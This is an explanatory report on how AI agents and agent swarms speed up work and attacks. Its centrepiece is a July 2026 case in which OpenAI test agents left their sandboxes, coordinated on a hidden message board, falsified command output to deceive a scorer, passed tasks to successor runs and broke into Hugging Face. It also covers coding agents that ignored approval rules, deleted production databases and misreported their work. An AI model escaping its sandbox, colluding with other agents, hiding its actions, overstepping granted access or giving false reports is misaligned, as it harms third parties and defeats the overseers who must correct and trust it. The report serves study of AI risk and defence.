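Subagents were more useful on larger jobs. Averaged over the three agents, they lowered the share of tests passed by 8.3 percentage points on the set with the smallest programs to build and raised it by 4.3 points on the set with the largest. Lyu and colleagues found a gain of 1 to 5 points on randomly drawn tasks, at 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost of a single agent.

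For a short episode, though, the score at a given time matters more than the score at a given cost, and subagents look better on that measure. Lyu and colleagues used two task sets. In one, the tests check each module of a program separately, and after five minutes the teams passed 47% of them and the single agents 17%. In the other, no test can pass until an agent has connected the modules, and the teams had no early lead. With Claude Opus 5.5 on two hard tasks, a team reached about the same score in two hours as a single agent did in four.

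### Projects with hundreds of agents

The largest gains on record come from work that splits into many pieces, each of which software can check. In September 2026, Anthropic published a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. A researcher and dozens of agents produced it in 11 days, using about 6 billion output tokens. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, reports that 1,000 agents then repeated the work in 28.7 hours, with a third as many tokens and no researcher directing them.

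One agent led 999 helpers. The agents claimed tasks and shared notes in a common database. This was important because agents in early attempts at the September proof had lost track of the project and stopped working together properly.

The second run was about nine times as fast, but extra agents explain only part of this. The agents used a newer model, had 47 lemmas that the first team had already proved, and wrote only a third as many tokens. Together they wrote about 70 million tokens an hour, against roughly 23 million in September, which is only three times as fast although there were probably at least ten times as many agents. Each agent averaged about 19 tokens a second, well below the 54 that a standard service delivers with GPT-5.6 Sol, presumably because the agents spent much of the time waiting for Lean or for each other.

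Software is harder to divide, but coordination has improved there too. At the start of 2026, the coding company Cursor had hundreds of agents build a web browser. They wrote over a million lines of code, according to Willison's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*. Fortune (2026) reports that the agents ran for a week without human intervention, and that Cursor's chief executive said the browser "kind of works".

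By July, Cursor had redesigned the system and tried it on another large job, rebuilding the database program SQLite from its documentation alone. *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin, 2026) compares the old and new designs using the same models and time limit. With the model Grok 4.5, the new swarm passed 80% of a hidden set of tests after four hours. The old one got so out of control that Cursor paused it within two hours.

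In the new design, planners only divide work and workers only carry it out. Cursor also wrote its own system for combining changes to the code, since the standard tools could not keep up with hundreds of agents. It handles about 1,000 changes a second at its peak, compared with a peak of 1,000 an hour in the browser project. Cursor's Lin suspects that swarms work mainly because each agent can concentrate on a narrow task, and less because the agents work in parallel.

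The models had probably seen SQLite's public source code in training, so a program new to them might take longer. Even so, four hours fits within the longer training attempts at Alibaba. Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, is sceptical that large swarms will make AI dramatically more capable. The SQLite result doesn't settle that, but a team can get much more done in an afternoon than a single agent, even if the single agent could do all the same work in a month.

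### Many attempts at the same thing

If one success is enough, subagents don't have to divide the job at all. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. Then the probability that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

$$P = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, at least one of 300 attempts will succeed about 95% of the time. If an attempt takes an hour, a single agent would need 300 hours. With 300 agents working in parallel, the total time is the length of one attempt, because there is nothing to merge.

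Making many attempts in parallel works only if the agent can recognise a success, which is easy with a break-in and hard with 300 drafts of a persuasive letter. Failures also have to be harmless. If each attempt has a 1% chance of alerting the security staff, 300 attempts also have about a 95% chance of alerting them, and their response time may shrink to minutes.

The bigger problem is the assumption that the attempts are independent. Copies of one model can try different approaches because the orchestrator gives them different instructions and their tokens are chosen randomly. But they have the same weights, so if the model lacks some piece of knowledge, every copy lacks it. A 1% success rate may therefore mean that each attempt has a 1% chance of success on any target, or that a few targets are fairly easy for the model and the rest are impossible. The table shows what 300 attempts at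 a single target achieve in each case.

| How the 1% average comes about | Chance that 300 attempts at one target succeed |
|---|---|
| Every target: 1% per attempt | 95% |
| Half of targets: 2%; the rest: 0 | 50% |
| One target in 10: 10%; the rest: 0 | 10% |
| One target in 50: 50%; the rest: 0 | 2% |

The formula for independent attempts gives the best case, because for the same average success rate, any variation between targets lowers the chance of success against a randomly chosen target.

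Results from Li and colleagues allow a rough check on real agents. Codex attempted 100 short programming tasks once with subagents and once without, and solved 71 each time. If the two attempts had been independent, with the same chance of success on every task, both would have failed on about eight tasks, but both failed on 20. The second attempt added nine tasks to the 71, fewer than half of the roughly 21 expected under those assumptions.

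An orchestrator can make the attempts less alike by giving subagents different instructions, using different models, or assigning them different targets. If 300 agents each try a different system, and the systems' weaknesses are unrelated, the chance that at least one gets in is back to 95% in every row of the table. Repeated attempts are therefore most useful to an agent that would be satisfied with access to any of several hundred systems. A reward-on-the-episode seeker would often need access to the specific machine that holds its score, and 300 copies may be hardly better than ten at getting into it.

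### Money, rate limits and chips

Running many copies for a short time is cheap compared with paying people. Lyu and colleagues list GPT-5.6 Sol's prices as $4 per million tokens of new input, $0.40 per million for input the provider has already stored, and $20 per million tokens of output. At these prices, a single agent rebuilding a program in their study took an average of 39 minutes and cost an average of $5.69. Three hundred such runs in parallel would cost about $1,700 and complete nearly 200 hours of agent work in the time the longest run takes. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna costs between a twentieth and a seventeenth as much per token, so the same number of tokens would cost around $100.

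Cheaper subagents don't always save money. When Lyu and colleagues had Sol direct cheaper Luna subagents, the teams scored slightly lower than Sol alone and cost more. At Cursor, however, Lin found similar quality whether the workers ran on expensive or inexpensive models. The studies used different models and tasks. Cursor had also built its system specifically for large teams, which may be why it could use weaker workers.

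Long projects cost far more. When Lyu and colleagues told a GPT-5.6 Sol orchestrator to use up to 20 subagents aggressively for several hours, runs cost about $500 on average. The second Fermat proof's 2 billion output tokens would cost $40,000 at Sol's prices, excluding input tokens.

An agent may not be able to run as many subagents at full speed as it can afford, because providers also limit how many tokens an account can use per minute. At the standard 54 tokens a second, 300 agents write 972,000 tokens a minute. If the account's limit were 500,000, only about 154 could work at full speed. Capacity on the fastest services is even more limited, so an agent may have to choose between a few very fast copies and many slower ones.

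These limits stem from the supply of chips. A thousand agents like the one in Erdil's Mistral example, each with 36 gigabytes of stored data about its history, would fill the memory of 450 H100 chips, not counting the space needed for the model itself. Newer models can store this data more compactly, but the total still grows with the number of agents. The agents also need ordinary computers to run their tools. Martin reports that a single shared machine reached its limits at about 100 agents, and that more than half of the runs of that size had to stop or restart. Anthropic solved this by giving each of the 1,000 agents its own small virtual machine.

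During training the developer pays for all this, and an agent can normally start only as many subagents as the developer's software allows. That number can be large, and a team doesn't need a human to design it. About 1,200 agents organised themselves in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

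## What did the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face show about speed and numbers?

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents broke into Hugging Face's servers while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills on something else. The agents had set up a message board to talk to each other, and about 65 hours after the first message, they ran their first code on Hugging Face's servers. Less than 13 hours later, they had administrator-level access across several of the clusters (groups of machines) that run its services. Two accounts published on August 26 give the times of the main steps: a technical report by OpenAI, and an investigation by two METR staff members and Redwood Research's chief scientist.

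### Why a test led to an attack on another company

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, the agent gets a program with a particular security flaw and has to use it to retrieve a secret string, called the flag, as proof that it got in. Some of the flaws can't be used that way. ExploitGym's developers think this is true of 30 to 40% of the programs. OpenAI counts 198 tasks, or 22%, that no model has solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

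OpenAI started the runs on July 7 and launched tens of thousands of agents. Each was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated environment without internet access, and some had budgets that let them run for several days. About 95% of the agents in the attack used an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, and the rest used GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking to measure everything the models could do. The runs were tests, not training, so they weren't strictly episodes, but each agent still had limited time to earn a score.

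An agent with an impossible task and days to spend on it had good reason to look for another way to pass. All the agents got software packages from the same internal server, where they could see traces of each other and leave messages. Within an hour of the first message on the main board, one agent posted a way to calculate the flag for any task, and another later confirmed that it worked.

The agents could have submitted those flags and received full marks, because OpenAI's version of ExploitGym didn't check how flags were obtained. But they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would review transcripts of their actions and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. They spent days trying to get around this nonexistent check, and turned to Hugging Face mainly because they hoped to find records there that would reveal how the scorer worked.

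### From the first message to the lockout

| Time (UTC) | Event | Time since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| July 7, about 21:00 | The first agents in METR's data start | |
| July 8, 00:06 | Agents reach the public internet | 3 hours |
| July 8, about 23:00 | First message on the main board | 23 hours |
| July 9, about 02:00 | 53 agents have posted 1,188 messages | 3 hours |
| July 10, 09:41 | An agent finds working Hugging Face credentials on the internet | 32 hours |
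| July 11, 04:38 | A Hugging Face server discloses internal data | 19 hours |
| July 11, 05:04 | Credentials from that server are on the board | 26 minutes |
| July 11, 16:07 | Agents run their first code on a Hugging Face server | 11 hours |
| July 12, by about 05:00 | Administrator-level access across several clusters | under 13 hours |
| July 13, 14:14 | Last recorded action, as Hugging Face locks the agents out | over 33 hours |
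| July 19, 12:03 | OpenAI's security monitoring raises an alert | 6 days |
| July 20 | OpenAI finds evidence of its own role | about a day |

Some of these times are estimates. METR's transcripts showed roughly when each agent started and stopped but not when it took each action, so the investigators estimated the action times from moments when an agent happened to see the time. When they checked this method against known times, 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, though a few were hours off where such moments were rare. The times of the steps at Hugging Face are more certain because OpenAI lists them to the minute and METR's estimates agree closely.

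The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's live servers, downloaded four private code repositories and collected keys to its databases, cloud accounts and internal messaging. In one cluster they could list everything an administrator can see, and in two others they started their own programs. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) found no evidence that they had tampered with its public models or datasets. The agents also never found a way to fool the scorer.

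Some steps were very quick. Credentials from the first server to disclose data reached the board in 26 minutes, and the agents had code running on several servers within two hours of running their first code. But the search that led up to that first code took days, and gaining control of the clusters took most of half a day after it ran. The case is therefore evidence that agents can take over large parts of a company's systems in hours, though not that they can do so in minutes.

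A more determined attacker might have been faster, because for most of the first 65 hours few of the agents were trying to get into Hugging Face. One agent asked the board for Hugging Face credentials at around 08:00 on July 9. The agent that found them didn't start looking until more than 25 hours later, and then found them very quickly. Agents also spent much of July 10 asking for access to private datasets, and some never got a reply. This waiting counts as *D* in the lead-time formula, the part that a faster agent can't shorten.

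### How long people would have needed

The comparison with human hackers comes from a July 23 Bloomberg story, reprinted as The Star's *OpenAI models pulled off hack in hours that usually takes weeks* (2026). Unnamed people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the models took hours to carry out an attack that would typically take a human a couple of weeks. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) repeats Bloomberg's comparison, so it is not a second estimate. Bloomberg's sources did not explain how they arrived at the estimate or which part of the attack the "hours" referred to.

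The second omission greatly changes the answer. Two weeks is 80 working hours, or 336 calendar hours. The table compares both figures with the time the agents took to reach administrator-level access, counted from three starting points.

| Counting from | Agents' wall-clock time | Speed-up over 80 working hours | Speed-up over 14 calendar days |
|---|---|---|---|
| First code on a Hugging Face server | under 13 hours | over 6× | over 25× |
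| Finding the credentials | under 44 hours | over 1.8× | over 7× |
| First message on the main board | under 79 hours | about 1× or more | over 4× |

"Hours instead of weeks" fits only the first row, and the comparison is fair only if the human's two weeks also start with code already running on a server. If the two weeks include finding a way in, one of the lower rows is a better match. The gap between the last two columns comes entirely from nights, weekends and other times when people don't work. Those times mattered in this attack because July 11 was a Saturday and Hugging Face locked the agents out on the Monday.

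None of these figures measures *s*, a single agent's speed relative to a person's, because hundreds of agents took part. If only 300 of them worked during those 13 hours, they put in 3,900 agent-hours, compared with 80 hours for the person. Most of that effort must have been duplicated, unsuccessful or aimed at things the break-in didn't require.

According to Willison, Hugging Face's team noted that a human attacker could have found and used the same weaknesses, and that the key difference was the agents' speed. The pace looks less extreme in the company's own records, which contain roughly 17,600 actions over four and a half days, 7,677 of them on July 11, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. The busiest day averaged about five actions a minute. A dozen people could keep that up for an hour or two, but it would be much harder for them to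 continue through the night while also reading hundreds of messages an hour from their colleagues.

The agents benefited from getting results quickly. The programs they left on Hugging Face's servers checked for new instructions every five seconds, so an agent could try something, see the result and try again with little delay.

### What the numbers contributed

By July 13, only about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents had used the main board, but they had posted more than 70,000 messages and files. Through the board, one agent's lucky find could help all of them. The agent that discovered the credentials was also the first to get a Hugging Face server to disclose data. A second agent repeated the trick and posted instructions, and a third built on this work and was the first to run code.

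Sharing progress on the board was more powerful than many independent attempts, because every agent could start from the furthest point that any of them had reached. Independent agents each start from nothing, so an agent stuck at the first step gets no help from another's success there. After the first disclosure of data, the share of agents taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90%.

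The agents also divided up the work. Once they had code running on Hugging Face's servers, many specialised in one part of the attack, and a few coordinators assigned the others to those parts. While it was active before the attack, one coordinator sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that could be traced back to that coordinator.

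The agents learned some things that no agent working alone could have learned. An agent stops running when it submits its answer, so it can't watch the scoring that follows. Several agents near the end of their budgets left behind small programs that would report to the board once scoring began, and one of these revealed the beginning of the command that started the scorer. Other agents risked crashing their own runs to test an idea for the group. A faster agent would not have helped, because each of these experiments could use up a whole run.

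Concealment techniques spread the same way. About 18 hours after the first message on the main board, an agent announced a method for falsifying the recorded output of its commands, and by the end of that day at least 30 agents had falsified output. METR found falsified output in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those it examined. All the cases it found were small tests, and the agents were trying to deceive the automated scorer, not people. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors use. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding, unless those logs are separate from the transcripts METR received.

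It is less clear how much having many agents shortened the attack. Hundreds of agents joined around noon on July 11, and the first code ran four hours later, but nobody knows how long one agent would have taken. OpenAI attributes the main chain of steps at Hugging Face to an instance of its research model, whereas METR credits different agents with different breakthroughs. If a person would need 80 hours for the last stretch, the agents were about six times faster, which is no more than the earlier rough estimate for a single agent at standard speed. Perhaps the attack's length depended on the steps that had to be done in order, and the extra agents mostly widened it.

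Coordination also failed at times, as it does in other large teams of agents. Agents duplicated work and ignored requests to wait. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan and went ahead when nobody replied. METR found it hard to judge how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them.

This evidence is unusually weak in one respect, because AI did most of the reading. METR had six days at OpenAI's offices and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. It used GPT-5.6 Sol to search them, spending about $400,000 in computing credits. These analysis agents made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time. METR warns that the analysis agents may have made the attackers look more impressive and better coordinated than they were. It also can't rule out that the analysis agents lied, since the same model had taken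 part in the attack. The message counts are more reliable than the accounts of who led whom, because they depend less on the analysis agents' judgement.

### What slow responses contributed

OpenAI had chances to prevent the attack. On June 26, agents in an earlier ExploitGym run gained administrator control of the internal package server. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and staff traced the activity to the test but advised that there was no need to stop it. They discovered how far the agents had got only a week later, when the agents' traffic made the server unavailable. OpenAI rebuilt the server, fixed the flaws it knew about and resumed testing on July 7. Agents were on the internet again about three hours after the first runs in METR's data began. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that the company missed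 or failed to act on.

Hugging Face responded faster, but still too slowly. Tom's Hardware, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the company ended the attack two days after detecting it. The agents took less than 13 hours to get from their first code to administrator-level access, so that access was well within their reach by the test for leverage, and they then had more than a day to use it.

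Part of the delay came from the defenders' tools. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but their safety rules blocked its requests, so it had to use a Chinese model instead. Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that defenders need tools close to the best available "within hours or even minutes".

The lockout also came when the attack was already fading. At about 01:30 on July 12, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at once, including the most important coordinators. METR thinks an outside process probably ended their runs, but doesn't know which one. Nobody knows how much further the agents would have got by July 13 if they had all kept going.

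OpenAI took far longer to realise that its own agents were responsible. It contacted Hugging Face on July 17, after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On July 20, after a separate alert, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. OpenAI learned of its role when it found out that Hugging Face had already revoked them while dealing with the attack (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). Agents had first reached the internet twelve days earlier.

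OpenAI now has automatic monitors that read the agents' reasoning, and it says they would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of spotting a problem, and it expects them to pause the work if they can't rule out a real threat within another 30. A response within about an hour would have been fast enough to prevent almost everything that happened at Hugging Face. But this is the company's own judgement in hindsight, and on June 27 people let the test continue even though the alert had worked.

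The missing safeguards limit how far the case applies to other AI systems. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that agents with the instructions and software of its commercial coding tool were less than 1% as likely to attack systems outside their task as agents without them. An ordinary customer's agent is therefore much less likely to behave this way. Training is different because, as OpenAI acknowledges, training and testing often run without the safeguards of its products. During training, the research model had already earned rewards for getting around the limits of its tasks.

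### What passed from one run to the next

The agent that started the main board called itself PHASEONE10841, after its task. About ten hours after the board's first message, a new agent with the same task and a much larger budget introduced itself. The older agent decided that the new one could take over its research. It sent a compressed file of notes on what it had already checked and what other agents were working on, so the new agent did not have to repeat that work. The new agent became the coordinator that sent a tenth of the board's assignments, and went on to direct hundreds of agents.

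The handover let the project last longer than any one run. An agent with an hour left could still contribute to a plan that needed two more days, as long as another agent was there to continue it. OpenAI launched further sets of agents on July 10 and 11, and those that found the board during the attack soon joined in. The credentials and instructions were already on the board, so they didn't have to rediscover anything.

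Deleting the agents' messages did not stop this for long. Agents had left notes for each other on the package server since May, and OpenAI erased all of them when it switched to a new server on July 6. Two days later the agents had a new board. They changed the format, putting messages in folder names instead of inside files (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI had trained its research model while the earlier boards existed, and found that training had reinforced the use of improvised channels like these. The habit of looking for other agents was probably in the model's weights, where deleting messages would not remove it.

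Six days after Hugging Face locked the agents out, other agents got a head start from material the first group had left behind. On July 13, the first group had stolen a key from OpenAI's package server that let them create administrator passes for it. They left the key and the code for using it where any agent could read them. On July 19, agents in a separate test found both and had administrator access again. The files were all they needed, although they ran on a different internal model and had neither the first group's conversations nor exactly its weights.

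That day is also the clearest measure of how much agents can do while people respond. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert at 12:03 UTC. By 14:43, agents had used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, in one of the company's cloud systems. At 15:59 they took full control of a machine underneath the package server, and at 16:48 one of them created a new administrator account. Staff began stopping the runs at 17:37, five and a half hours after the alert, and deleted the account just after midnight.

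## What control over computer systems can be gained or destroyed in minutes?

OpenAI's agents took days to break into Hugging Face, but some kinds of control over computers can be gained or destroyed much faster. An agent that already has access to a system can wipe it in seconds, and a program that copies itself can reach most of the machines open to it in a few minutes. Taking over an unfamiliar company network is slower because the attacker has to gather information and make decisions along the way.

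### Deleting data in seconds

Companies often let coding agents work close to the production database, which holds the live data their customers use. In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing an agent from the software company Replit and had forbidden it to change anything without approval. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted live records of more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies anyway. It also told Lemkin that the data could not be restored, but he restored it. The agent wrote that it had destroyed months of work "in seconds", but this is weak evidence of the timing because the agent was wrong about the recovery.

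Two cases from 2026 have more precise timings. In April, an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 took nine seconds to delete the production database and backups of PocketOS, a start-up that makes software for car rental businesses. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the outage lasted 30 hours. In September, an agent repairing a developer's software mistook links for ordinary folders, followed them into the live project and deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds. TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine* took this account from a Reddit post that the developer has since deleted.

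| Case | What the agent deleted | Time taken | What people recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Records of executives and companies | "Seconds", by the agent's account | The data |
| DataTalks.Club, February 2026 | A course platform's servers, database and backups | One command, at about 11 pm | The full database, 24 hours later |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Production database and backups | 9 seconds | All the data |
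| A developer's project, September 2026 | 48,218 files | 103 seconds | Not the project's file history |
| A Swedish TV season, October 2026 | The finished edit | Unknown | Nothing, though the raw footage survived |

None of this required a fast model. At PocketOS a single request did all the damage, and a person could have sent it just as quickly. In the lead-time formula, *W* is close to zero because whoever gave the agent access had already done the work. At PocketOS nobody had meant to give the agent that access. According to Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, an account from PocketOS's hosting company, Railway, the agent was working on an unrelated task when it found a key on the user's computer that gave far more access than the task needed.

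Whether the loss was permanent depended mainly on whether a copy existed that the agent couldn't reach. alexeyondata's *How I Dropped Our Production Database* describes how the owner of DataTalks.Club lost the automatic backups along with the database. Amazon's support staff then found a copy that didn't appear in the customer's account. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reports that Railway also recovered PocketOS's data, although at first it seemed unable to. The September developer was less lucky, and SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* mentions criticism of the lack of remote backups.

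It is less clear whether an AI agent caused the Swedish case, in which a TV show's entire edit was deleted weeks before release. A newspaper's sources blamed an agent, but the broadcaster blamed "the human factor" after its own investigation, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*. The backups had also failed, so the producers had to re-edit the whole season.

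Railway's website already gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the interface that programs use deleted data immediately. In response, Railway added the same 48-hour delay to that interface. This raises *D* for permanent destruction to two days, far longer than the training attempts at Alibaba. The delay may not prevent a temporary outage, though, which could be enough for an agent that only needed to disable a monitoring system until its score was recorded.

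People may also lose time because an agent misreports what it has done. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave agents email accounts and control of their own virtual machines, and twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make them fail. In several cases an agent reported finishing a task when the state of the machine contradicted the report. One agent disabled its entire email program to protect a secret but did not properly check that the secret was gone. An owner who believes such a report may stop looking for the damage or for the backup.

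These incidents became news because they were dramatic, so they can't be used to estimate how often agents delete data. They also all appear to have been accidents. Deleting something gives an agent leverage only if that thing was an obstacle to it, such as a log that the grader reads.

### Spreading between machines in minutes

A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another without anyone's help. Slammer, one of the fastest on record, appeared shortly before 05:30 UTC on January 25, 2003, and infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. In *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003), Moore, Paxson and colleagues put the total number of infected machines at 75,000 or more. Their first report, *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003), found that this number initially doubled every 8.5 seconds.

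This kind of growth starts out exponential and slows as the worm runs out of new machines to infect. If *N* machines are vulnerable, one is infected at the start and the number at first doubles every *d* seconds, then the number infected after *t* seconds is

$$I(t) = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\,2^{-t/d}}$$

With *N* = 75,000 and *d* = 8.5, the formula gives 133 infected machines after one minute, about 14,000 after two and about 73,000 after three. The real worm took somewhat longer, because after about three minutes its own traffic was clogging the networks it spread through. A defender who stopped it after one minute instead of two would have saved nearly 14,000 machines. After an hour, almost every vulnerable machine was already infected, so waiting another hour would have made almost no difference.

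The spread is fast because every infected machine immediately starts infecting others, with no orchestrator needed to assign the work and no results to merge. The critical path is about 16 doublings, since doubling one machine 16 times gives 65,536 machines.

How quickly a worm doubles depends on how long it has to wait for replies. Code Red, a worm from July 2001, had to wait for an answer from each address it tried, and its numbers doubled only every 37 minutes. It eventually infected more than 359,000 machines, and the formula estimates that it took about 13 hours to reach 90% of them. Slammer didn't need an answer, so only network capacity limited its speed.

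Many sites were blocking Slammer's traffic within an hour, which is quick by ordinary standards, but by then the worm had infected nearly every machine it could. Moore and colleagues conclude that the blocking relieved the networks but did not limit the spread. They add that if the worm had gone quiet after ten minutes, identifying the attack would probably have taken hours or days.

Slammer gave nobody much control. Its only harmful instructions were to copy itself, and the cancelled flights and failed cash machines were side effects of the traffic this created. The ten minutes also don't include the time its author spent writing it. An agent would have to do that work within the episode, and it would need a flaw that thousands of machines shared. Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw Slammer used months before the worm spread in 2003.

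NotPetya, in June 2017, did far more damage. Attackers whom the US and British governments identified as Russian military hid it in an update to an accounting program that many Ukrainian companies used. Once inside a company, it copied itself across the internal network and made the computers unusable. Wired reported in 2018 that it brought down the network of a large Ukrainian bank in 45 seconds. Maersk's chairman said the shipping company had to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs, which took ten days.

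The destruction in the NotPetya attack took minutes, but the attackers had been preparing for much longer. The security company ESET found that they had already tampered with an update in mid-April, about ten weeks before the attack.

An accident in July 2024 suggests how much an attacker could do with control of a trusted update channel. CrowdStrike, an American security company, sends updates automatically to the machines it protects. The company sent out a faulty update at 04:09 UTC on July 19 and withdrew it 78 minutes later. By Microsoft's estimate, the update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, over a hundred times as many as Slammer is known to have infected. Unlike a worm, the update didn't have to search for machines, because they were all set up to accept it.

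Many of the crashed computers could not start up to receive the correction, so staff had to repair them by hand. CrowdStrike reported six days later that about 97% of the affected machines were running again. An agent that controlled such an update channel could reach millions of machines within an episode, but it would need a separate break-in to gain that control, probably against a well-defended company. Suppliers can also send an update to a small group first and watch for problems, which adds a delay that an attacker can't easily avoid.

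### Breaking into networks in hours

Unlike a worm, an intruder in a company network usually has to work out what each machine is for, which accounts can access it and where the valuable data is. An agent's speed matters most in making these decisions.

Security companies measure *breakout time*, the time between an attacker's first access and first move to another machine. For criminal groups, it averaged 29 minutes in 2025, and the fastest took 27 seconds, according to CrowdStrike (2026). The company calls this a 65% increase in speed over 2024, which implies an average of about 48 minutes that year. In one intrusion, the attackers began copying data out within four minutes. In its August report, CrowdStrike (2026) describes a group that stole data less than five minutes after taking over an account.

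These figures measure time from when the attacker gets inside. Finding a way in may have taken weeks, or the attacker may have bought access from someone else. Increasingly, one criminal group breaks in and another carries out the main attack. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), which summarises investigations by Google's security firm Mandiant, puts the median time between the break-in and the handover at more than eight hours in 2022 and 22 seconds in 2025. The first group now often installs the second group's tools during the break-in, which removes the wait without requiring anyone to think faster.

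In Mandiant's 2025 cases, attackers had been inside a company's systems for a median of 14 days before anyone discovered them, up from 11 the year before. An attack lasting a few hours would have ended long before that. The median covers only intrusions serious enough for a company to involve Mandiant and leaves out attacks that automatic systems stopped at once, so a typical attempt probably has much less time.

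Most of these intruders were people using software, some of it AI. Kutscher attributes the vast majority of breaches in 2025 to human and systemic failures, and does not regard it as the year when breaches were the direct result of AI. But in November 2025 Anthropic reported an espionage campaign in which AI did most of the work. A group that Anthropic believes was sponsored by the Chinese state used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations and got into a small number of them.

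Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work and that people stepped in at only four to six important decisions in each intrusion. A person might spend minutes reviewing what Claude had done over several hours. At its busiest, Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second. Its mistakes, such as reporting passwords that didn't work, slowed the attackers because they had to check its results. An agent acting alone would not have to wait for human approval, but it would have to catch its own errors.

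Tests on simulated networks provide a success rate, which is rarely available for real attacks. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026 the institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32, which it did in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, and newer models would probably do better.

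A single agent working at six to 20 times human speed, the rough range estimated earlier, would do 20 hours of human work in one to 3.3 hours. Several of the training attempts at Alibaba lasted that long. Parallel attempts would also help more here than against randomly chosen targets. All ten attempts were on the same network, so the 30% is the success rate for that network, not an average over easy and impossible ones. If that rate is accurate, five independent attempts have an 83% chance of at least one success. But with only ten attempts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%. At 7%, five attempts would have only a 30% chance of at least one success.

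The simulated network also had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. A company monitoring its network would notice five simultaneous attempts more easily than one. In the attack on Hugging Face, which took place on a real network, hundreds of agents needed just under 13 hours to get from their first code to administrator-level access.

An agent may need to control much less than a whole network, however. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* describes an Australian who asked an AI assistant to move him up the waiting list for a fitness class. The assistant found that the booking system let any user cancel another's reservation, and it removed a stranger from the waiting list. The breach was trivial, but an agent whose score is stored in a single record might need no more control than this.

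### Whether defenders gain the same speed

Defenders can use fast AI too, so the gains on the two sides might cancel out, and in detection they at least partly do. CrowdStrike (2026) reports that AI agents now generate 2.5 times as many leads for its investigators as people do, though this figure doesn't measure how early the leads came or how many were false alarms.

Detection is only the first part of the response time. Suppose software takes an hour to detect an intruder, staff take two hours to decide to cut off a server, and cutting it off takes five minutes. The response time is then 185 minutes. If detection becomes 60 times as fast, the response time falls only to 126 minutes, and an attacker that needs 90 minutes still succeeds. If software also makes the decision in a few seconds, the response time falls to about six minutes, which is fast enough to stop the attacker.

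Companies hesitate to let software decide because a wrong decision can be expensive. Moore and colleagues note that Slammer was unusually easy to block because hardly any important traffic used the same network port. Blocking a more common kind of traffic could have done more harm than the worm. Defensive software caused the CrowdStrike outage, and it crashed so many machines because it could act on all of them at once.

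Repairs are slower still. Companies usually start by patching the software (installing a corrected version), but attackers often strike first. Chinese groups exploited critical flaws within 24 hours of someone publishing a working demonstration, according to CrowdStrike (2026). Mandiant estimates that in 2025 attackers began exploiting flaws an average of seven days *before* a patch was available. AI can help write patches sooner, but companies still have to test them and find a time to restart their systems. After a destructive attack they may have to rebuild everything, and criminals now make this harder by deleting the backups first.

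Factors other than speed are also changing the comparison between attackers and defenders. SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike finds AI systems under direct attack as exploit windows shrink* (2026) notes that CrowdStrike's latest annual report counts automated attacks for the first time, so a change from earlier editions may partly reflect the new method. Companies also seem to be getting better at monitoring their own networks. The victim found the first evidence itself in 52% of Mandiant's 2025 cases, up from 43% in 2024.

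A lockout during the episode could stop a reward-on-the-episode seeker, while patches and rebuilding come too late. False alarms do less harm to AI developers than to most companies, since a false alarm in training wastes some computing time, whereas a bank that wrongly shuts down its own servers also shuts out its customers. A developer could therefore let software pause a suspicious run without asking anyone. This helps only if the developer does it, and on July 19, 2026, OpenAI's staff did not begin stopping its agents' runs until five and a half hours after the alert.

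### What still takes weeks or longer

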